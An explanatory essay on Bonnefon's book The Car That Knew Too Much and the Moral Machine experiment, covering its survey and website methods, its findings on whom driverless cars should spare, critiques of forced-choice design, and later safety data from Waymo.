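# The Car That Knew Too Much: Jean-François Bonnefon's account of the Moral Machine experiment

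## The book and the making of the Moral Machine

*The Car That Knew Too Much* is a short book by the French psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon about a research project he helped run. He and his colleagues asked the public whom a driverless car should save when it cannot save everyone. They began with ordinary surveys, then launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016. Visitors see an unavoidable accident with two possible outcomes and click on the one they think the car should choose. By the time the team published its main results in the journal *Nature* in October 2018, visitors had made about 40 million of these choices.

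Bonnefon has a doctorate in cognitive psychology and works at the Toulouse School of Economics for the CNRS, France's national research organisation. The French edition of his book, *La voiture qui en savait trop*, came out on 2 October 2019 and ran to 192 pages. MIT Press published the 176-page English edition, *The Car That Knew Too Much: Can a Machine Be Moral?*, on 12 October 2021. The bookseller Readings listed a paperback for release on 3 February 2026.

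The English edition has 25 chapters in fewer than 150 pages of text. The first is called "A Technological Thriller", and the next dozen follow the project roughly as it happened, from "Dubai, May 2015" through "The First Experiment" and "The Birth of Moral Machine" to "Viral". Later chapters cover the wider argument over driverless cars, including "Mercedes-Benz vs. Barack Obama" and "The Uber Accident". The website's results do not appear until chapter 20, "Forty Million Responses". In the excerpt that MIT Press published as *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon writes in the first person and calls his two main partners Azim and Iyad.

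Azim is Azim Shariff, a psychologist who was at the University of Oregon when the project began. Iyad is Iyad Rahwan, who led the Scalable Cooperation research group at the MIT Media Lab. On his *Moral Machine* page, Rahwan refers readers to the book for the full story of the experiment. The book is one participant's version, though, and others have written theirs. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza, who did most of the work to build the website, published a short memoir of it on the day the *Nature* paper appeared. Awad had already described the site's design at length in a master's thesis.

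### The trolley problem, programmed in advance

The team's accident scenarios derive from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 in an essay on abortion. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think that turning it is acceptable. In a variant, the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Many of the people who would turn the tram refuse to push the man, although both actions kill one person to save five. Philosophers use such pairs of cases to work out which features of an action matter morally, and psychologists use them to study how people actually judge.

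The puzzle has little practical bearing on human drivers, since a person about to crash does not deliberate. A driverless car is different because people decide beforehand how it will behave. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) argued in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that the software must include rules for these situations even if they never arise, and that someone must settle the rules well before the cars reach a world market. Even if no engineer writes code for dilemmas, a car whose only emergency instruction is to brake in its lane is following a rule that somebody chose, which is to stay on course whoever is there.

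The paper sets out three cases. In the first, which is close to the original tram problem, the car can kill several pedestrians or swerve into a single passer-by. In the second, it can kill one pedestrian or its own passenger. In the third, it must choose between several pedestrians and its passenger. Unlike in the tram problem, a potential victim in the last two cases is also the customer. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore gave manufacturers and regulators three aims that may conflict, which are to be consistent, to avoid public outrage and to avoid putting off buyers.

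### From Dubai to *Science*

Bonnefon's account reaches Dubai in May 2015. Between June and November, the team ran six online surveys of US residents, who were recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid 25 cents each. The samples ranged from 182 to 451 people and totaled 1,928. Each survey varied a few things, such as the number of pedestrians in the road or whether a family member was in the car. Respondents mostly approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of people, but were reluctant to buy one.

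The setbacks in the chapter "Initial Setbacks", which follows the one on the first experiment, did not delay the team for long. A first version of the paper went online in October 2015, before the last survey was complete, and the press was covering it within days. MIT Technology Review's *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill* (2015) came out on 22 October, and its headline almost certainly gave Bonnefon the title of his seventh chapter, "Programmed to Kill". The journal *Science* published the finished paper on 23 June 2016.

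By then Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had a follow-up ready. Awad and Dsouza write in *Inside the Moral Machine* that the idea came about six months earlier, when the three were discussing what to do next at the Flour Bakery on Massachusetts Avenue, a few minutes from the main MIT building. Rahwan sketched it in a notebook and took it to Awad and Dsouza, who worked in his group. They spent a month trying out designs.

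A website appealed to them because so many things might matter in an accident. A survey of a few hundred people can test whether respondents would save ten pedestrians over one passenger, but not also whether they care about the pedestrians' age, sex or fitness, or about who had the green light, in every combination. In his master's thesis, *Moral Machine*, Awad (2017) counted the combinations. The site draws on 20 characters, including a cat and a dog, and puts up to five of them on each side of the choice. Six contrasts determine which characters face each other: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, fit against less fit, female against male, and high against low social standing. These rules yield 1,421,927 distinct line-ups. Each line-up has 18 versions, because there are two options for which group dies if the car swerves, three for whether passengers are at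 stake and on which side, and three for the pedestrian signals. This gives 25,594,686 scenarios.

Awad judged that paying people to answer on this scale would be prohibitively expensive. Forty million answers make about three million sessions of 13 scenarios, which at 25 cents a session would have cost roughly $750,000. Even 40 million answers come to fewer than two per possible scenario, so the team could not learn what people thought of each accident separately and had to estimate the effect of each attribute across all of them.

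### A quiz that people would share

The Moral Machine needed a very large number of unpaid volunteers. Bonnefon had some experience with this. According to a 2019 profile in Le Monde, he drew on an earlier website of his, built around a role-playing game. In an interview for Politique Internationale's *The autonomous car*, he recalled that the approach depended on an "ultra-popular, even viral, questionnaire". Awad and Dsouza modelled it on personality quizzes.

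A session has 13 scenarios, two for each of the six contrasts and one completely random. In each scenario, the visitor sees two pictures side by side and clicks on one. The pictures use simple icons for the characters and a skull for each person who will die. Almost all the text is hidden unless the visitor clicks a button. The session ends with what Awad calls a "personality mirror", a page of sliders that shows how much each factor seemed to affect the visitor's choices and how the average user compares. The page also has links for posting the result on social media. Visitors can also design their own accident scenarios and browse and discuss other people's.

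In a later interview, *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Awad conceded that some of these decisions "were not ideal for a scientific experiment". He and his colleagues would have liked to know as much as possible about the participants, but they cut the questions and text to a minimum. For the first four months, the site did not ask visitors their age, sex or country, though it could infer location from their connection. The team then added an optional survey on demographics, politics and religion. In the data behind the *Nature* paper, 492,921 people filled it in, about a fifth of the participants.

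According to Awad, most of those who did answer were men in their twenties and thirties with low incomes and at least some college education. He defended this skewed sample in two ways. He argued first that psychologists' usual samples are no better and often worse, which is partly fair, since the 1,928 people in the earlier surveys all lived in one country. He also argued that technically minded internet users are the most likely to adopt driverless cars and to have formed a view of them. That is a good reason to consider their views as buyers, but a much weaker reason to rely on them in a study where many of the potential victims are pedestrians, who are at risk whether or not they ever buy such a car.

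The quiz format had smaller drawbacks too. The explanation of each scenario was behind a button, so a visitor in a hurry could decide from the icons alone, without reading that the brakes had failed or which group was crossing on red. Anyone could play twice or give joke answers, and a person who returned for a second session had already seen how the average user chose. The results shown to each visitor were also a weak measure of that person's preferences, since only two scenarios in a session were designed to test a given preference, such as one for the young.

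Some of the characters were included partly for entertainment. In the thesis, Awad ranks criminals and homeless people low in "social value" and doctors, executives and pregnant women high, but says he does not endorse the ranking. In their later analysis, *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) left criminals, doctors and pregnant women out of the nine factors they measured, explaining that these characters mostly served to make the scenarios less repetitive.

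### Launch and spread

The website opened on 23 June 2016, the day the *Science* paper came out, and the team thought of it as only a companion to the paper. It crashed thirty minutes later. Awad and Dsouza were on their way to a conference in Chicago and could do nothing until they landed. They worked on the site over a mobile hotspot in the taxi from the airport, then in the hotel lobby, and through most of the next day. In their memoir they describe a two-day emergency, but in the interview Awad remembered the site crashing constantly for the first few weeks. Both accounts may be right, since in the memoir they claim only "a semblance of stability" after that first weekend and describe months of further work on capacity.

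The largest wave of visitors came in early October, when Reddit users voted the Moral Machine onto the discussion site's front page twice. More came after popular YouTubers, including Jacksepticeye, filmed themselves playing and agonising over their choices. Whatever rule a player had settled on tended not to work for the next accident, which made for good videos. The site was also popular on Japanese Twitter and on VK, the Russian-language social network, for which the developers had made special sharing buttons.

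By the end of 2016, according to the memoir, the site was available in nine languages besides English: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. For each language, two bilingual native speakers translated the text and then translated it back as a check. Besides bringing in more visitors, the translations made comparisons between countries more reliable, because on an English-only site the answers from Brazil or Japan would have come from the minority there who read English comfortably.

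The team had not originally planned to compare countries. Awad and Dsouza say that as the data grew, they noticed that a map of their respondents looked like the world's lights at night. The team then brought in Joseph Henrich and Jonathan Schulz of Harvard, who study differences between cultures, and Richard Kim, a colleague from Rahwan's group, to help with the analysis by country. Collecting the 40 million decisions took 18 months. The *Nature* paper was published in October 2018 with eight authors. Awad and Dsouza were listed first, and Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan were the corresponding authors.

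### Who built it, and how many people answered

Awad and Dsouza built the Moral Machine at MIT, with substantial help from their lab mate Pai-Ju Chang. Bonnefon was one of the three people who conceived the project, and Awad thanks him and Shariff for significant contributions to the design. Some accounts give Bonnefon too much of the credit. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Car That Knew Too Much* (2021) calls the Moral Machine "a site that he built", and CNRS News' *The Ethics and Morals of Self-driving Cars* (2017) had earlier named him as the developer of the "simulator". In the MIT Press excerpt, Bonnefon describes his role more carefully than his reviewer does, writing that he launched the project with Azim and Iyad.

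The large participation figures that circulate for the Moral Machine count decisions, not people. The *Nature* data contain 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In the accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues put the number of people at over 2.3 million, or about 17 decisions each, a little more than one session. In the published abstract they say only "millions of people". By June 2021 the number of decisions had more than doubled to nearly 100 million, according to the abstract of Bonnefon's talk *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2021).

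Counts of participants are less consistent. Awad's thesis reports about 3 million users by May 2017, more than the manuscript reports for a larger set of decisions. He may have counted everyone who visited, while the later paper counted only those whose answers the team could use. Awad wrote of more than four million participants in *Your (future) car's moral compass* and spoke of more than eight million in the interview marking six years of the site. Bonnefon's figure in Politique Internationale, from about 2025, is almost 10 million. These later totals include many people who played after the team closed the data set for the *Nature* paper, so the published findings rest on the first two or three million.

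## What the surveys and the website found

The six surveys of 2015 measured the gap between the driverless car Americans approved of and the one they would buy. The Moral Machine did not cover buying, but it included far more kinds of victim and far more countries.

### The six surveys

In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could either kill its one passenger or run over ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. The same people then rated the most moral way to program such cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties). The median rating was 85. Bonnefon and colleagues call a car "utilitarian" if it minimises casualties even when that means sacrificing its own passengers. Only 67% of respondents expected real cars to work that way, so if anything they thought future cars would be too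 protective of passengers.

In a survey of 451 people, approval of sacrificing a car's passenger depended on how many pedestrians it would save, which ranged from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but respondents clearly favoured the sacrifice when it would save five or more.

In the next survey, the team asked 259 people to imagine riding in the car with someone else, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative aboard, they rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, with an average between 54 and 66 out of 100. But when they rated how likely they were to buy a car that would make that sacrifice, the median was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians.

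A fourth survey, of 267 people, found the same split. Respondents divided 100 points among several algorithms, first by how moral each one was, then by how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and finally by how likely they were to buy a car with it. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for likelihood of buying.

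### Why a life-saving rule could cost lives

Bonnefon and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person is tempted not to. Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, and fewer people would die on the roads if every car minimised casualties. But whatever cars other people drive, each buyer is safer in a car that prioritises its passengers. If all buyers reason this way, hardly anyone buys a utilitarian car, and more people die than necessary.

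Governments often solve such problems by compulsion, for example by requiring children to be vaccinated before starting school. The last two surveys tested whether people would accept this for cars. Among 376 respondents, support for a legal duty to sacrifice was higher for algorithms than for human drivers, but average support was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The final survey asked 393 people how likely they were to buy a driverless car with and without such a regulation. The median rating was 59 without it and 21 with it.

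This is why the team warned that a rule could save lives in each crash and still lead to more deaths overall. Suppose that human drivers in some country kill 1,000 people a year and that driverless cars would prevent 90% of those deaths, the most optimistic figure the paper cites for accidents, leaving 100 deaths a year. If a utilitarian rule saved ten of those 100 people each year but put off enough buyers to delay the changeover by one year, the delay would cause 900 extra deaths. The rule would need 90 years to make up for them. The argument is much weaker if driverless cars are only slightly safer than human drivers, since a delay would then cause few extra deaths.

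It also depends on whether the fall from 59 to 21 reflects what buyers would do. Respondents gave these ratings after reading about a crash in which the car might kill them, and in some versions their child. They knew almost nothing else about the car. Real buyers would also think about price, convenience and the car's overall safety record, so the true drop in demand is probably smaller. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the gap reflects opinion at the very start of a public debate and may not last.

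### How the Moral Machine measures a preference

The Moral Machine varied nine factors at once: the six contrasts between characters, plus swerving, the presence of passengers and the pedestrian signals. The site set these at random for each accident, within some limits. Over millions of accidents, the young and old groups therefore faced much the same mix of circumstances, so any difference in how often visitors spared them must come from age.

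Awad and colleagues used a measure called the average marginal component effect, which is the difference that one attribute makes to a character's probability of being spared, averaged over all the other attributes. For humans and pets it is 0.58, which means that visitors spared the humans in about 79% of choices between the two, not 58%. According to the paper's supplement, the scenarios behind this figure always put humans on one side and pets on the other, and each choice spares exactly one side. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1 and differ by 0.58, so they are 0.79 and 0.21.

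The figure depends on that pairing. The team later added some accidents with similar groups on both sides, such as humans against humans, but left them out of the main results. If these had made up half of the data, a human's chance of being spared would have been the average of 79% and 50%, or 64.5%, and a pet's would have been 35.5%. The effect would have dropped to 0.29 even though people's preferences were the same. The nine effects can therefore be compared with one another, but not directly with figures from a study that pairs its victims differently.

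The *Nature* paper shows most of the effects only in a graph. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) give numbers for all nine in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. The last column below shows these numbers as shares of choices, converted in the same way.

| Preference | Effect | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 75% |
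| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Some of the labels are broader or narrower than they look. "Younger over older" covers children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly. The status effect comes only from accidents that set executives against homeless people.

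The team also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower. Visitors spared the baby in a pushchair most often, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

The weak preference for pedestrians is hard to reconcile with the earlier surveys, in which only 23% of respondents would kill a passenger to save one pedestrian. Part of the explanation may be that in the surveys the passenger died if the car swerved, while on the website doing nothing could kill either group. Visitors to the site were also judging strangers, and nobody asked them whether they would ride in the car.

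### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues found that age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to the choices of visitors who answered the optional survey, and that none reversed a preference. For example, men and women both spared female characters more often than male ones, though the preference was stronger among women.

Countries differed more. The team took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and put each country's nine effects on a common scale. An algorithm then grouped the countries step by step, starting with each one on its own and repeatedly merging the most similar groups. The resulting tree has three main branches:

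- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and some places with French influence.

The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. The preferences for pedestrians and for people crossing legally were about as strong in all three clusters.

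Scores for individual countries show how much countries within a cluster can vary. The project's results site rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest gets 0 and the country where it is strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores of four countries. For sparing more lives, the United States has 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. For sparing the young, Mexico has 0.68, the United States 0.63, Japan 0.28 and China 0.10. Japan's zero means that no ranked country had a weaker preference for sparing the larger group, not that Japanese visitors were indifferent to numbers.

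Awad and colleagues then looked for national traits that correlated with these differences. Visitors from individualistic cultures had stronger preferences for sparing the larger group and the young. Those from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. Where incomes were more unequal, visitors favoured executives over homeless people more strongly, and where women had better health and survival prospects, visitors were more inclined to spare women. Visitors from countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to answer more like Americans.

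The correlations range from 0.29 to 0.50. Even the strongest leaves about three quarters of the variation in countries' rankings unexplained. The team suggests possible reasons for the correlations, such as that people who see more rule-breaking tolerate it more, but does not claim to have established any.

The estimates for the smallest countries are also rough. If 101 people each play one session, they make only about 200 choices about age, which gives a margin of error of around ±0.12 on an effect of about 0.5. That is enough to move a small country far up or down the rankings, though sampling error hardly affects the United States, which had 448,125 respondents.

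### Who answered

Visitors chose whether to take part. Young men were heavily over-represented, and only 27% of those who filled in the survey were women. Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered by reweighting their American respondents to match the US population. They sorted people into 300 combinations of age, sex, income and education, found respondents for 280 of them, and gave more weight to under-represented groups. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers. That exception matters because the central question of the *Science* paper was whether a car should protect its passengers.

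The team acknowledges that the method also assumes that the women who played resemble the women who did not, and likewise for every other group. Reweighting cannot correct for an interest in technology or a taste for online quizzes. The team also did not apply the method to the other 129 countries, where the problem may be worse. If the visitors from a poor country are mostly well-off graduates and those from a rich country are more mixed, some of the apparent difference between the two countries is a difference between classes.

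Awad and colleagues argue that the match with known cultural groupings is a good sign for their data. Careless clicking would not produce such a pattern, but the measured strength of each preference could still be wrong for the population as a whole.

The team had better answers to the worries about the quiz format. Visitors who opened the written description of an accident showed larger effects than those who saw only the icons, so confusion over the pictures had probably weakened the results. When the team analyzed only each visitor's first complete session, before the visitor had seen how other people chose, the preferences kept the same direction and order.

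Replications on other samples mostly agree with the website's results. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the American and British populations. Those who had to choose between two groups of victims gave answers close to the Moral Machine's global results. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025) tested four of the nine preferences on 34 people in a German laboratory while recording their brain activity. Participants favoured humans, larger groups and pedestrians. Their slight preference for staying on course was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss an effect of 0.06.

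### The missing option

Bigman and Gray's main objection was that the website forces people to discriminate. A visitor who thinks a car should ignore age still has to kill either the child or the pensioner. The two psychologists therefore gave about half of their respondents the option to treat both groups equally. When respondents had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those given the extra option chose equal treatment.

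Age and numbers mattered more to people. According to Paulo and colleagues, 96.1% preferred children to the elderly when forced to choose, but only 22.2% did when they could choose to treat both equally. Support for saving the larger group fell from 99.6% to 60%.

The team replied in the same issue of *Nature*. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the equality option did not. One could also describe the equality option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less appealing. Bigman and Gray had already run a second survey, of 843 Americans, in which the equality option said that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of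 the questions, so the wording had mattered. Even so, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex, 84.7% wanted it to ignore status, and 61.1% wanted it to ignore age. On the question about the number of people, 81.6% now preferred to save more lives.

The team also argued that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, and that if millions had done so, age would have come last among the nine factors. But that would follow only if nearly everyone had ignored age. Suppose that half of the visitors ignored age and the other half always saved the younger group. The average effect would be 0.5, almost exactly the 0.49 that the website found, so the result is compatible with a great many people wanting age to play no part. This also complicates later uses of the data. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, scores AI models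 by how close their nine effects are to the human averages, so a model that ignored age would get a lower score.

The team's stronger evidence came from data it had not published before. After a session, visitors could adjust a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 people who used the page, the most common settings favoured humans over pets, saving more lives, the young and lawful pedestrians. The most common setting was the midpoint for sex, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians against passengers. The sliders clearly differed from visitors' choices only on social status, where visitors had favoured executives over homeless people but most often set the slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggested that the choices had revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

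The sliders are not a neutral test either, because each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict those choices, which would have kept the age slider tilted towards saving the young.

The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both sets of data show that most people want to save more lives, and that few would want a car to choose by sex, fitness or social status. The main disagreement is about age. Hardly anyone in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted to favour the elderly, so the website's data correctly show that people lean towards the young when they have to choose. But those data cannot show how many people would rather the car ignored age.

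Equal treatment also leaves open what the car should do. Bigman returned to this question with two of the philosophers and lawyers who had assessed the dispute. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics don't influence the decision. A car that ignores sex still needs another rule for choosing between a man and a woman. It could choose at random, alternate between staying on course and swerving, or always stay on course.

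They offered each of these as the third option in dilemmas about age, status and sex. Impartiality was again the main preference, and the rule respondents liked best was to stay on course, which had been the weakest of the nine preferences on the Moral Machine.

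## Bonnefon's case for asking the public

*The Car That Knew Too Much* presents the Moral Machine's results as part of a larger argument about how many accidents society should allow driverless cars to have and which accidents the cars should prevent first. Bonnefon considers the second question even harder than the first. He approaches both convinced that using driverless cars to save lives is morally acceptable and even imperative.

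### How many accidents to allow

Bonnefon sees a consensus forming that driverless cars should be allowed on the road once they have fewer accidents per mile than human drivers. He gives an example of how this rule can mislead. Suppose human drivers cover a billion miles a year and kill seven people, and driverless cars are 30% safer, so they kill five over the same distance. People who no longer have to drive may travel more, and if they travel twice as far, the cars will kill ten people a year, even though each mile is safer.

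With these numbers, total deaths exceed the old level once travel grows by more than 40%. If the car were 90% safer, travel would have to grow more than tenfold before deaths passed the old level. Bonnefon also points out that the five victims may not be among the seven who would have died anyway, so some of them might have survived if they had been driving themselves. He leans towards accepting this for the sake of the larger number saved.

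People also have to want self-driving cars. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver has nine accidents for every ten that average drivers have. An average or poor driver would be safer in it, but a very good driver would not, and most people think they are very good drivers. Psychologists call this bias illusory superiority, or the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional Minnesota town where all the children are above average.

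Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed 3,000 Americans to measure the effect. They asked some respondents what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and 93% answered 10% or more. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), the team's paper on the research, gives a median answer of 66%. Other respondents ranked themselves against all American drivers. Most believed they were safer than three quarters of those drivers, and 5% gave themselves the top score of 100.

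The 93% is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 and could not say that they drove worse than average, so someone who set it at random would have had about a 90% chance of choosing 10 or above. Most drivers can also be safer than the average. If the worst tenth of drivers cause half of all accidents, the rest have 44% fewer accidents each than the average driver. The ranking question avoids both problems, because only half of drivers can be in the safer half.

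People who thought they drove better wanted a driverless car to be safer. Those who considered themselves 10% safer than average would accept a car that was 10% safer, while those who considered themselves 70 to 95% safer wanted one that eliminated around 90% of accidents. Only 11% of respondents would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Bonnefon concludes that even a car that prevented 30% of accidents would not interest most consumers, because they would wrongly think they drove better.

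Public acceptance matters because self-driving cars can save lives only if people use them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, estimated that introducing the cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers, instead of waiting for near-perfect ones, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years.

Bonnefon calls for research to help people compare their own driving with a car's. But an experiment the team ran in May 2018 suggests this would not be enough. The team told about half of 1,925 online participants about illusory superiority. Those who were told ranked themselves, on average, at the 61st percentile for safety, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human taxi drivers, but not significantly less of driverless cars. Participants overall wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to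 be safer than only 68%. Some of the resistance seems to come from distrust of machines, regardless of how people rate their own driving.

### The 90% promise and the Uber death

Supporters of driverless cars have often promised that the cars will prevent 90% of accidents. In his 2017 article for CNRS News, Bonnefon called this the most optimistic projection and explained that it assumes human error causes 90% of accidents. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), he and his colleagues based their case on the cars preventing at least some deaths, even if they fall short of 90%.

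By 2021 the team argued that the promise itself did harm. Shariff and colleagues point out that investigators tend to blame human error when they find no obvious fault in the vehicle or the road, and that some of those crashes would have happened anyway. Driverless cars will cause accidents of their own. People may then feel betrayed, since they react more strongly when a safety device hurts someone. In one earlier experiment, participants awarded fire victims higher damages when a smoke alarm had caused the fire than when a refrigerator had.

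Bonnefon devotes a chapter of the book to the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by an Uber test car in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car was not choosing between victims. The safety driver was not watching the road. In the 2021 paper, the team compares the attention this death received with the neglect of some 37,000 others on American roads that year. They also cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. They suggest that companies should talk less about safety and more about easier commutes.

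### What has happened since

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, now has enough cars on the road to test some of this. In September 2026, Waymo reported on 270 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. It calculated that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

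The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. According to its safety page, Waymo starts from police reports, adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. In the data up to March 2026, the estimated human rate is 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 for Waymo. Without adjusting for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 73%, still far above the 10% or 30% that worried Bonnefon.

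Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not carry over to other roads. The results also don't allow a reliable comparison of deaths alone, because human drivers would kill only about two people in 270 million miles at the rate in Bonnefon's example.

Many people are willing to ride in driverless cars. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

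If Waymo's figures are right, even the typical survey respondent, who claimed to be 66% safer than average, would be safer in one of its cars. The figures undermine the team's suggestion in 2021 that the public's safety demands might be unrealistically high, since Waymo seems to have met many of them, at least in the cities it serves. They do not refute the survey itself, whose most pessimistic result was for a car that is only 10% safer.

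Riding in a driverless car is a smaller commitment than buying one, though. Someone who hails a Waymo pays for a single trip and would often otherwise have been driven by a stranger, while a buyer spends far more and gives up driving. The survey's 11% figure was about taking a ride with Uber or Lyft, so ridership is directly relevant to it, but Bonnefon uses the research to ask who would buy such a car. The number of rides also doesn't show how many people refuse to get in.

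Driverless taxis have also produced extra driving, though not quite in the way Bonnefon imagined. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. The cars therefore drove about 1.9 miles for every mile with a rider, close to the doubling in Bonnefon's example. If the 82% reduction applies to those miles too, there would still be about 65% fewer injury crashes than if the passengers had driven themselves the same distance. Doubling the miles cancels the benefit of a car that is 30% safer, but not at the level of safety Waymo reports.

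### Which accidents to prevent first

Bonnefon agrees with critics that the accidents in the Moral Machine are extremely unlikely. In normal driving, a car makes small adjustments that change how much risk each person faces, rather than choosing whom to run over.

His main example is a car passing a cyclist while a second car is about to overtake the first. The less space the first car leaves for the cyclist, the greater the cyclist's risk and the smaller the risk to the people in the two cars. One driver could pass cyclists too closely for a lifetime without injuring anyone. But if tens of thousands of driverless cars do it, slightly fewer passengers and slightly more cyclists will be injured each year. Someone has to decide how a fleet's small driving choices should spread the risk of accidents among passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and others. Bonnefon and his colleagues call this the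 statistical trolley problem.

Engineers on Google's first driverless-car project had already made a choice of this kind. They trained the software to predict that children would behave more impulsively than adults, which presumably meant giving children more room. That protects children but can slightly increase the risk to someone else on the road.

Bonnefon cites the bull bar as a precedent for regulating such choices. It is a frame of metal tubes on the front of a car that protects the car in collisions with large animals. In towns, it offers passengers a little protection but makes collisions more dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists. British experts estimated in 1996 that bull bars caused two or three extra pedestrian deaths a year in the United Kingdom. Their study began a long process that, according to Bonnefon, led to a ban throughout the European Union. But the EU's 2005 directive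 allows frontal bars that pass pedestrian-safety tests, though rigid metal bars generally cannot pass them.

He admits two difficulties in doing the same for software. The first is that a car's treatment of cyclists results from many small decisions that even its makers may struggle to predict, whereas a bull bar is a single, visible part. The test-based approach to bull bars would partly solve this, because a regulator could set limits on the resulting injuries without inspecting every line of code. The second difficulty is that the regulator would first need a lot of driving data, and some people would be hurt while the cars collected it.

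Bonnefon's other difficulty is that nobody has defined a just distribution of accidents. Regulators could ask manufacturers to keep today's proportions, but these reflect drivers' reflexes and the design of roads, not anyone's idea of fairness. Keeping them could also mean more deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians. One program reduces these deaths to 12 and 8, keeping the proportions the same, and another reduces them to 15 and 3. The second program saves two more people, but three more occupants die than under the first, and counting deaths does not settle whether that is fair to them.

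Waymo's data show that a fleet can change the distribution considerably. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes up to March 2026 with the number Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| With a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | −84% |
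| Rear-end, between vehicles | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| All types | 863 | 156 | −82% |

Pedestrian crashes fell from about 9% of all crashes to 4%, while rear-end crashes rose from 16% to 47%. Every group in the table was safer than with human drivers, so no group was clearly put at greater risk to protect another. But a different program might have protected cyclists more and passengers less, and we can't tell from these figures whether that would have been fairer.

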